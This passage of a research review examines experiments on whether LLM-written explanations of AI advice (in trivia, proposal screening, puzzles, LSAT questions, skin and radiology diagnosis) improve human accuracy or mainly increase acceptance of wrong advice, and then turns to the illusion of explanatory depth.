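The acceptance rates below are from the experiment, and the other columns are calculated from them. d′ measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and a more negative c means they accept answers more readily.

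| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative d′ values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions for which most people already believed the wrong answer, so when the AI gave that answer, it matched what they expected.

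Explanations made people more inclined to accept answers, lowering c by about 0.25 both with and without sources. They had a less consistent effect on how well people told right answers from wrong ones (d′), which rose by 0.17 without sources and fell by 0.05 with them. Accuracy rose by three points without sources because acceptance of right answers increased more than acceptance of wrong ones. But Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between those two increases, so the gain in accuracy is weak evidence that explanations improved people's judgement.

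When there were no sources, participants also rated Theta's justifications almost the same for right answers (5.52 out of 7) as for wrong ones (5.51). Their confidence in their own final answer rose whether Theta was right or wrong. In written comments, 28 participants said that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one called the bare answers "too hard to trust". Withholding the explanation made these participants more sceptical of right answers as well as wrong ones.

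### Sources and contradictions

Sources improved d′ more than explanations did. When answers came without an explanation, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers by about six points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten. A reader who opens a good source can check the answer against the population it gives for Brazil. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify.

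However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source still got the answer right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

When the answer was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing much of the sources' benefit. People may have felt less need to open the links after reading a full justification. They clicked slightly less often when there was an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

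Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in ways that revealed the error. For the question about Brazil, for example, Theta answered yes but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which means about half of South Americans live in Brazil. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with these explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident, and the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

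Even so, readers accepted the answer about seven times out of ten when the text contradicted it. To catch the Brazil error, a reader has to notice that the two figures matter and do some simple arithmetic. The explanation lets readers check the answer but doesn't prompt them to, and a fluent paragraph gives little sign that anything needs checking.

In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with photographs. Participants identified dog breeds with the help of an image classifier. They always saw a Grad-CAM heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. In half of the conditions, they also read an explanation written by GPT-4o. The explanations made participants more confident and more likely to accept the classifier's wrong predictions, but did not improve their overall accuracy.

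Adding text raised confidence most when the classifier was right, so a supervisor who rechecks the labels that people are least sure about would benefit. But participants accepted more of the classifier's errors, and any gain on correctly classified dogs was too small to raise their overall accuracy. Every condition included a heat map, so the effect of adding text to a bare prediction may be different.

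### When experts supply the right answer

Organisations also use AI for judgements that have no known correct answer. MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, screens the many proposals it receives for its yearly challenges to decide which deserve a closer look. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment on this first screening. In it, 228 evaluators assessed 48 real proposals for improving access to health care, making 3,002 decisions to pass or reject a proposal.

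The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4, and the same recommendation with a written rationale. Some criteria were factual, and others required personal judgement. The researchers have published several accounts of the experiment, and their conclusion about the rationales has become less favourable over time.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) mainly reported how closely people followed the AI. Evaluators with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. On the subjective criteria, evaluators followed the AI's recommendation 12 points more often when it came with a rationale, but the rationale made no significant difference on the factual criteria.

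The paper describes creative evaluation as a task without a single correct answer, so its results can't show whether the extra compliance was good or bad. It does warn that persuasive rationales could lead people to accept the AI's assessment uncritically. Yet the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* treats agreement with the AI as a benefit in itself when summarizing the research. It calls the version with rationales "particularly effective" and points out that evaluators were more likely to follow it.

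The next version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), did assess quality. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than people working alone. The rationales increased compliance with the AI but did not improve quality further, and there were signs that they led people to reject more of the promising but unconventional proposals. The researchers suggest that evaluators used a rationale's coherence as a shortcut for judging whether it was right.

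Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newest version as finding that recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with a rationale. In the 2025 version, people who read rationales still did better than people without AI. A different benchmark or a new analysis of the same decisions could explain the change.

Wright also reports that the rationales had their strongest effect when the AI recommended rejection. They made evaluators more likely to reject proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers think evaluators relied on the persuasive text instead of doing their own checking, and so corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes.

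Some of the figures are available only second-hand, from Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a blog post by a technology company. The post reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, while people who never saw the AI's recommendations made the same choice 54% of the time. It adds that the rationales reduced mistaken approvals but increased mistaken rejections. If so, the rationales partly replaced one kind of error with another.

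The balance between these errors matters at an early stage because a weak proposal that gets through will be reviewed again, while a good one that an evaluator rejects may never get a second look. Similarly, a bank learns when a borrower defaults but not whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. An explanation that makes refusals easier to accept can therefore cause mistakes that nobody discovers.

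### Can a panel decide which proposals are good?

The correct answer in the newest version is the verdict of four human experts. Several opinions are usually more reliable than one, and random assignment also helps, because any quirk in the panel's taste should affect all three conditions about equally. An expert can often settle a factual criterion by reading the application.

Accuracy is harder to judge on subjective criteria. Another four experts might reach a different verdict, and even a unanimous panel can't know whether a project would improve anyone's health. Lane and colleagues noted in the 2024 version that the quality of a creative idea is often hard to measure even after someone has carried it out. That version also found the effect of the rationales in judgments on the subjective criteria, where the panel is the least reliable standard.

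Agreement with the panel can also be misleading if the AI and the panel share the same preferences. If both favour conventional proposals, for example, evaluators who follow the AI will agree with the panel more often, and their decisions will seem to have improved even if they are passing over the best ideas. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that recommendations brought evaluators closer to expert opinion and that rationales did not bring them closer still, but weaker evidence about which proposals deserved to advance.

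### How the four experiments compare

All four experiments compare people who read an LLM's text with people who had the same AI advice without it.

| Experiment | What the text was added to | Right advice | Wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marusich and colleagues | A prediction | Accepted somewhat more often | Acceptance rose at least as much | No significant difference |
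| Kim and colleagues | An answer without sources | Acceptance rose from 67.2% to 78.2% | Acceptance rose from 78.2% to 82.8% | 44.5% to 47.7% |
| Naiseh and colleagues | A prediction with a heat map | Any gain was too small to raise overall accuracy | Accepted more often | No improvement |
| Lane and colleagues, newest version | A recommendation | Fewer mistaken approvals | More mistaken rejections | No improvement from the text |

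Together, these experiments give stronger evidence than any one of them that text makes people accept more wrong advice. Marusich and colleagues found the effect in an unplanned analysis, and Lane and colleagues had to rely on a panel to judge which advice was wrong. But the same pattern appeared with tables, trivia, photographs and funding proposals, and unrelated flaws are unlikely to have produced it every time.

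The evidence that text makes decisions less accurate is much weaker. Researchers report no clear drop in accuracy when text accompanied the AI's advice in the experiments with tables, trivia and photographs. The MIT Solve experiment comes closest to showing a drop, because in the newest version recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. Explanations can also lead people to accept more correct advice, as they did with Theta. In these experiments, the text mainly made people more willing to agree with the AI, and the effect on accuracy depended on how often the AI was right.

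### Would newer and more accurate models change the results?

All four experiments used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are considerably older than the models people now use. Marusich and colleagues gave their prompts to two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the accuracy of the predictions and the style of the texts. They do not expect that repeating the experiment with these models would substantially change the results. This is reasonable, but they tested only the models' output, and readers might respond differently to texts that score similarly.

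Better models could also make the remaining errors harder to catch. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, readers were less likely to accept a wrong answer when the explanation contradicted itself. If newer models produce fewer contradictory explanations, readers will lose one of the few clues they used.

The error rates matter more. The researchers made Theta wrong half the time, but a current system would do much better on questions such as the population of Brazil. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, then over 1,000 questions without sources, explanations would have led them to accept about 99 more right answers and about five more wrong ones. Their accuracy would have risen from 62.7% to 72.1%.

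That is a substantial benefit for an organisation with an accurate system and reluctant users, even if the users have become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the users would still do much worse than the AI alone, which would get 90% right. The organisation might also be able to increase agreement more honestly by telling people how often the system is right. And the five extra errors could outweigh the 99 gains if a wrong answer does far more harm than a right one does good.

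The calculation also assumes that people would treat an accurate system as they treated Theta. But people may stop checking answers if they find a mistake in only one in twenty, rather than one in two. None of the four experiments varied the AI's accuracy to test this.

However, low accuracy is sometimes realistic. People with the same census record can have very different incomes, just as loan applicants with identical files can differ in whether they repay. GPT-4o's error rate in Marusich and colleagues' experiment is therefore more realistic than Theta's, and a newer model may not improve on it much.

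### Paid volunteers and fixed texts

Participants in online experiments have little reason to check an answer carefully. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75, and people spent about 50 to 90 seconds on a question, depending on the format. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, a larger bonus for correct answers reduced overreliance, so people with more at stake might also catch more of an LLM's mistakes.

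The MIT Solve experiment is the best evidence that the effect isn't limited to people paid small amounts to answer trivia questions. Its evaluators judged real proposals, and in the 2024 version the effects were similar for 72 experts and 156 community screeners. But Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, funded it or reviewed for it. These people knew the screening process, but not necessarily much about health care. Physicians and other specialists who use AI in their own field may respond differently.

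The same version of the paper reports a more encouraging result, based on evaluators' mouse activity. When the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked through its advice more thoroughly were more likely to overrule it, especially if it came with a rationale. The rationale may have given them something to check. But the researchers only observed how much people engaged with the advice and did not assign it, so these evaluators may have already doubted the recommendation and been looking for reasons to overrule it.

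Participants in these experiments also judged a fixed text, whereas a chatbot user can ask for evidence, point out a contradiction or request the case for the other answer. This might expose a weak argument, or it might give the AI more opportunities to persuade. Kim and colleagues let participants write a follow-up question, although Theta never replied. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% of participants wrote a question after seeing the answer alone, compared with 27.6% after also reading an explanation.

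## Which readers and which tasks benefit?

LLM explanations did little to improve average accuracy in the experiments with tables, trivia, photographs and funding proposals. But an average can hide tasks where explanations help and readers who are misled by them. Cohen and colleagues tested similar kinds of help on visual puzzles and logic questions, and found LLM explanations far more useful for the logic questions.

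### Visual puzzles

Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, which the solver picks from eight options. In the staged experiment with these puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Because an unchanged average could hide a gain when the AI was wrong and a loss when it was right, Cohen and colleagues split 206 of the decisions by whether the AI was right. When it was wrong, people were correct 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%. The change in accuracy did not differ significantly between the two cases. These figures combine LLM rationales with heat maps, and a study of 27 people is too small to rule out a modest effect.

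People's confidence in their own first answer mattered much more. When that answer differed from the AI's, people with the lowest confidence switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for people with the highest confidence. The researchers found no sign that this pattern depended on the type of explanation.

In their next two experiments, Cohen and colleagues split people into groups of 20. In one, 100 people solved puzzles, and in the other, 80 answered questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). Everyone answered ten questions, and everyone outside the unaided group saw an AI's answers, six right and four wrong.

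| What people saw | Correct on puzzles | Correct on logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | Not tested |
| AI's answer | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and LLM explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer and heat map | 55.0% | Not tested |
| Answer and expert's explanation | Not tested | 55.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| AI alone | 60.0% | 60.0% |

On the puzzles, seeing only the AI's answer more than doubled people's accuracy. Adding an LLM explanation raised accuracy by another 3.5 points, still slightly below the AI's own accuracy. People who read the explanation accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. People who saw a probability for each option accepted fewer right answers (75.8%) but recovered from more than twice as many wrong ones (37.5%).

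The revised version of *The Persuasion Paradox* no longer claims that probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and error recovery on the puzzles than explanations did. This weakens what looks like a good argument for showing probabilities in place of prose. The first version's significance test counted six groups, although only five contained people. The sixth was a calculated policy that takes the AI's answer when its top option leads the next by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise keeps the answer of a person in the probability group. This policy would have scored 69.5%, the best result on the puzzles.

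The groups also saw answers from different AIs. The LLM group saw answers and explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The heat maps and probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles. The group with bare answers saw five from each AI. The researchers chose the ten puzzles separately for each group so that every source gave six right answers and four wrong ones. The low recovery rate with LLM explanations may therefore be partly due to the puzzles Claude got wrong, which may have been harder for people too.

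### Logic questions

The logic questions gave the best result for LLM explanations so far. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% of the right answers and recovered from 27.5% of the wrong ones. With the LLM explanation, they accepted 89.2% and recovered from 47.5%. Both rates improved, whereas persuasion alone would have raised acceptance but lowered recovery.

With 200 decisions per group, a 24-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The small number of questions is a bigger worry, because all the recovery rates depend on the same four wrong answers. If one or two of the four LSAT explanations contained contradictions, as some did in Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment, the recovery rate would be a poor guide to other questions.

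The explanations were also unusual because they commented on every answer option, which most explanations in the earlier experiments did not. ChatGPT-5 wrote them in response to a prompt that asked for a sentence or two on each option and its confidence in each, and participants saw the unedited output. A reader who doubted the recommended option could therefore read about the others. The gain may come more from these comments on all the options than from the argument for the AI's choice.

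Cohen and colleagues instead emphasise how well written explanations suit the task. To use a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn sentences back into positions and shapes while holding the grid in mind. An LSAT question is already in words, so the explanation can break the argument into steps the reader can follow. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support this account of visual tasks, since drawing the route on the maze reduced overreliance but describing the same route in words did not.

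But a match between words and task cannot explain why the LLM's text worked so much better than the experts'. Both were written text about the same kind of question, yet readers recovered from 47.5% of wrong answers with the LLM's text and 36.2% with the experts'. The expert arguments were the short ones from Bansal and colleagues' study, where they had not significantly improved accuracy either. The LLM's text differed from them in authorship, length and probably coverage of the other options, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

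Probabilities did badly on the logic questions because ChatGPT-5 usually gave its chosen option a very high probability, whether or not that option was right. DCNet spread its probabilities more widely on the puzzles, and they matched its accuracy more closely.

### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared readers instead of tasks. In their first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Everyone saw an image classifier's verdict on each photograph, with a confidence score. The classifier was right on ten of the 12. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation: a heat map, a set of similar images with the same label, or a paragraph by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

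AI help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change for each group in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| The same with a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| The same with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| The same with an LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

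Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if they differed mainly in how strongly they persuaded people. The extra harm from LLM text on wrong verdicts, compared with showing only the verdict and score, was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the differences in overall accuracy between the formats were not.

The LLM text still has the highest average accuracy, because the classifier was right five times out of six. The text added 4.8 points to the bare verdict's effect on accuracy when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a worse classifier, the text would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But accuracy weights a missed melanoma and a needless trip to the doctor equally. Most of the benefit from AI help came from recognising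 harmless moles, so the average is a poor measure of whether people became safer.

In one example of how the text misled people, the classifier labelled an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation supported the label with standard warning signs, such as "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay reader can see in the photograph that the halves differ, but she doesn't know that a benign mole can look like this too. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features, but often cited criteria that the image met only in part.

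Readers also had trouble judging the quality of the text. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people followed it more with LLM text than with a heat map (by 11.7 points) or similar images (9.2 points). *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account of the research from MIT's medical engineering institute (IMES), adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, LLM text made people's confidence a poorer indicator of their accuracy.

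The researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. More cautious text might have persuaded fewer people, but it would probably also have reduced the gain on correct verdicts.

### Were the physicians harder to mislead?

The second experiment involved 153 primary care physicians who had practised for six years on average. Each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. The AI, another image classifier, was right on about 79% of the cases.

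This was a much harder task. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and their three diagnoses included the right one 16.1% of the time. AI help raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 points. Most of the improvement came from the prediction itself. Physicians who saw only the prediction and confidence score gained about 25.8 points on their first diagnosis, while those who also read an LLM explanation gained 17.7. The difference of 8.1 points was not significant (95% confidence interval −20.7 to +4.4), so the explanations may have done some harm or a little good. Only about 38 physicians saw each type of explanation.

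Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient, because wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy whatever type of explanation they saw. This is good for patients up to a point, but it is weak evidence that the physicians recognised the errors, because they had very little accuracy to lose. Suppose a photograph shows a rash from Lyme disease, the physician thinks it is atopic dermatitis, and the AI diagnoses pityriasis rosea. If she adopts the AI's diagnosis, the AI has misled her, but her score doesn't change because her first answer was also wrong. The experiment with moles had only two options, so anyone who abandoned their own answer for the AI's wrong one gave up a correct answer and lost a point.

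The physicians also passed over a lot of good advice. With AI help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time. Even if all of those correct diagnoses came in cases the AI got right, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in only about four in ten of those cases. They often seem to have put the AI's suggestion second or third, since one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time. A physician who seldom puts the AI's suggestion first will not lose much accuracy when it is wrong. This caution is sensible with an unproven tool, but it doesn't show that the physicians knew which advice to reject.

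To separate expertise from task difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the same photographs to 320 medical students. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only on images the AI also got right. More students than physicians met this definition (p = 0.037), and more people with little experience of skin disease met it than people with greater experience. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects against wrong advice.

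The definition weakens that conclusion. Each person saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong, so a student who ignored the AI completely but didn't know those conditions would also count as deferential. The same problem affects another finding, that deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8%, against 72.5% for the rest). Less able people are more likely to misjudge the two images the AI got wrong, whether or not the AI influences them. It is still plausible that people who know less defer more, and the puzzle solvers with low confidence in their own answers did follow the AI more often.

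### A benefit for physicians' confidence

LLM explanations did help the physicians in one respect, by bringing their confidence more in line with their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with LLM explanations and 0.08 without AI, a significant difference (p = 0.018). The correlation persisted when the AI was wrong, while the other formats weakened it.

This matters in a clinic because an unsure physician can order a test, ask a colleague or refer the patient. If she is reliably less sure when she is wrong, some of her mistakes will be caught before they affect the patient, even though her first diagnosis is no more accurate. Xu and colleagues suggest that the physicians were wary of LLM text and so thought harder about it. But the main comparison is with unaided physicians, not with those who saw only the prediction. The result is promising, but the correlation comes from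 a small group and needs a larger test.

### When the AI's answer comes first

In both experiments, half the participants judged each image before seeing the AI's advice, and the other half saw the advice from the start. The second group then reconsidered each image with the advice hidden, so everyone judged each image twice. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for lay people (p = 0.65) or physicians (p = 0.57).

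The researchers nevertheless recommend that people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, because more participants counted as deferential when they saw the AI's answer first. Among lay people, the share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19.0 points, in the group with LLM explanations. According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. *Nature Medicine* published the final article in 2026. Its abstract, as reproduced in Stanford's *All Publications*, says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". The milder wording fits the evidence better, especially because the measure depends on so few images.

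### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit for physicians. The researchers recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. All of them diagnosed the same 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case included a patient description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

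The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 23 to 30. One group worked alone, and the others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| GPT-4's advice | Cases GPT-4 got wrong | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5 of 20 | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 7 of 20 for the one listed first, 4 of 20 for the whole list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
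| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 4 of 20 | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Part of the headline gain of 12.2 points comes from having GPT-4's diagnosis. Comparing step-by-step reasoning with a single diagnosis better measures what the reasoning adds, which is 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2, p = 0.040). But the "single diagnosis" texts contained more than a prediction. They averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step texts, and some paraphrased the case. All three groups with AI help were less accurate than GPT-4 alone.

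Spitzer and colleagues think that the steps helped radiologists judge whether to follow the diagnosis. By contrast, when the first diagnosis in the five-diagnosis list was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their answer between 63% and 80% of the time, depending on whether the justification was sound. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and so discourages people from thinking of a sixth. Commenting on every option may help on a multiple-choice test, where the right answer is always listed, but may do harm in a clinic, where the right diagnosis could be missing from the list.

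The steps look less helpful when compared with a single diagnosis. Based on counts worked out from the published percentages and group sizes, radiologists who read the steps adopted about 92% of GPT-4's right diagnoses and 30% of its wrong ones, while those who got a single diagnosis adopted 89% and 28%. The corresponding values of d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, are about 1.9 and 1.8. The comparison is rough because the two groups faced different errors, but it gives little sign that the steps helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes.

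Some of the benefit may come from more accurate AI diagnoses. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and it got 16 of 20 cases right instead of 15. Radiologists would adopt the extra correct answer about nine times in ten, so it could account for up to 4.4 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways, with different results. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the steps still had an advantage over a single diagnosis (p = 0.016). When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. Accuracy on those cases was 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 94.0% with the steps and 95.8% with the list. These cases were easy (unaided radiologists got 77.6% of them right), so the formats had less room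 to differ.

Adjusting for decision time and for the length of the texts and answers reduced the advantage over a single diagnosis to 2.5 points. Adjusting for time may be too strict, because if the steps work by making radiologists spend longer on a case, it removes part of their effect.

### What could reconcile the two results with physicians?

LLM advice helped both groups of physicians compared with no AI. The groups differed only in the effect of adding the text to the diagnosis, which was a loss of 8.1 points for the primary care physicians and a gain of 7.2 for the radiologists. Both confidence intervals include gains of one to four points, so the true effects could be closer together than these estimates.

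The comparison groups also differed. Primary care physicians who got no explanation still saw the AI's confidence score, which gave them some idea of when to doubt it, but radiologists given a single diagnosis did not. An explanation can add more when readers have no other clue to the AI's reliability.

The two experiments also produced their texts differently. In the skin experiment, one model made the prediction and GPT-4V then wrote a justification for it, so the text could not improve the prediction. GPT-4 reasoned step by step to reach the radiology diagnoses, and that reasoning may have made them more accurate. Greater accuracy would matter to a hospital that cares only about the final diagnosis, but it would come from the model's reasoning rather than from anyone reading the steps.

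Expertise could also explain the difference. The radiologists were working in their own specialty, while the primary care physicians were looking at skin conditions they mostly failed to recognise. A specialist who reads that a lesion has a certain feature can look for it on the scan and knows what it implies, whereas a non-specialist may not be able to find or interpret it. If expertise is the reason, dermatologists should benefit more from explanations of skin images than primary care physicians do.

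There is some evidence that explanations help dermatologists diagnose melanoma more accurately. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports on 76 dermatologists who used an AI that explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The gain is small, and the explanations were purpose-built rather than written by an LLM. In an earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence compared with conventional AI. Xu and colleagues, who found no significant difference in final accuracy in their own study, cite this earlier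 one as finding the same.

Among the radiologists, by contrast, extra expertise made little visible difference. Step-by-step text was associated with higher accuracy both for those with fewer than 12 years in radiology and for those with more. When specialists judged cases from their own subspecialty, their accuracy was 13.0 points higher with step-by-step text than with no AI, and 7.9 points higher with a single diagnosis. These gains were similar to those in the whole sample. Perhaps all the radiologists already knew enough to use the text, and expertise matters only below that level.

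The radiologists also had more to check the text against. Each of their cases included a written history, so they could quickly confirm that the patient had the fever or weight loss that a step relied on. The primary care physicians had only a photograph. One experiment could separate these possible causes. It would give specialists and generalists the same cases, with and without the history, and vary the text while keeping the AI's diagnosis fixed.

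### Does ease of checking explain the pattern?

Several of these results fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify. The puzzle solvers had to translate sentences back into shapes before they could check anything. Lay people could confirm that a mole was lopsided but not that it was cancer. Primary care physicians had a similar problem with diseases they seldom recognised. LLM text did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer alone in any of these cases.

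The logic questions fit the theory only with some adjustment. Fok and Weld had classed written arguments about LSAT questions as uncheckable in 2023, before Cohen and colleagues ran their experiment. That classification is the closest the theory came to making a prediction in advance, and the result went against it, since the LLM explanations lifted people 12.5 points above the AI alone. It seems natural to call these explanations checkable, because a reader can compare a comment on an argument with the argument itself on the same screen. Comments on every option may also be easier to check than an argument for one. But reclassifying the explanations for either reason would again mean deciding what is checkable after seeing the results.

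The radiology experiment fits worst. Specialists who had the scans and a history did better overall when they could read GPT-4's reasoning, but apparently not because they checked it. Checking should have made them less willing to adopt a diagnosis when the reasoning was faulty, yet they adopted GPT-4's right diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0% when it contained errors. They were also no better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses than radiologists who saw no reasoning.

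Radiologists may have checked the diagnosis and not the explanation. Once GPT-4 names a disease, a specialist can look at the scan and see whether it fits. This would explain why faulty reasoning didn't stop them from accepting a correct diagnosis. But radiologists who got a single diagnosis could do the same, so this doesn't explain why the longer text helped. The text may have made correct diagnoses more convincing or prompted a longer look at the scan, or GPT-4's extra correct case may account for most of the difference.

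Researchers could test the theory more fairly by first measuring how easy each explanation is to check. They could time how long readers take to confirm or refute its claims, then use those times to predict which explanations will reduce overreliance. The maze experiments came close to this because the researchers could set the difficulty by changing the size of the maze. Researchers can't adjust a skin photograph or a loan file in the same way, but they could still time a pilot group checking what an LLM says about one.

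## Why do readers feel that they understand the system?

In a study by Cohen and colleagues, people solving visual puzzles became more confident after an explanation, but no more accurate. One possible reason is that the explanation made them feel they understood the AI. Researchers usually measure this felt understanding by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement such as "I understand how the model works". Tested understanding is how well people can use what they have learned, usually to predict what the system will do in a new case.

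After reading the story about the overdrawn account, the loan officer might rate her understanding of the system at 6 out of 7. A researcher could test this by giving her the file of another applicant, who also has an overdrawn account but has a steady job and some savings, and asking whether the system will refuse him too. The researcher could also ask whether the first applicant would have got his loan if he had been employed. The story lists what counted against the first applicant but doesn't show when one fact outweighs another. She could get both questions wrong and still feel that she understood the system.

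### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this kind of gap the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their test. They first taught people to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. People then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of the mechanism, answered a question that required knowing it, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

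The second ratings were lower. People knew at least as much about zips at the end as at the start, so the drop suggests that their first ratings were too high.

General overconfidence doesn't fully explain the result, because people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. People can easily check whether they can name a capital city, but it is harder to check whether they can explain a mechanism, because there is no obvious point at which the explanation is complete. People who can name the parts of a device may also assume that they know how those parts work together.

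An LLM's explanation of a refused loan could encourage both mistakes. It names the parts (the account, the job, the savings) and presents a calculation as something like a story. The officer may be able to retell that story and mistake this for knowing how the system works.

Keil (2003) argues in *Folkscience* that a rough outline of how things work is often good enough, partly because people can rely on others who know more. A driver, for example, can leave the engine to a mechanic. But the bank employs the loan officer to catch the system's mistakes, so other people rely on her.

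Some researchers question whether the lower second rating shows an illusion. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suggest that people may interpret the first rating question differently from how the researchers intended. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works and probably wants to know how to connect their phone, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, people who say they understand zips may mean that they can use one, until having to explain the mechanism shows them what the researcher meant.

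This would also fit *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, which found that explaining one thing can lower people's ratings of how well they understand something unrelated. But it doesn't make the first rating any more useful to a bank, because an officer who says she understands the system may only mean that she knows how to use it.

### Can people predict what a lending model will do?

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to explainable AI. Participants played private lenders on a lending website. A model used seven facts about each borrower to predict the risk of default. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a table whose colours showed each fact's SHAP value, with red for facts that raised the predicted risk and blue for facts that lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the prediction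 by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%.

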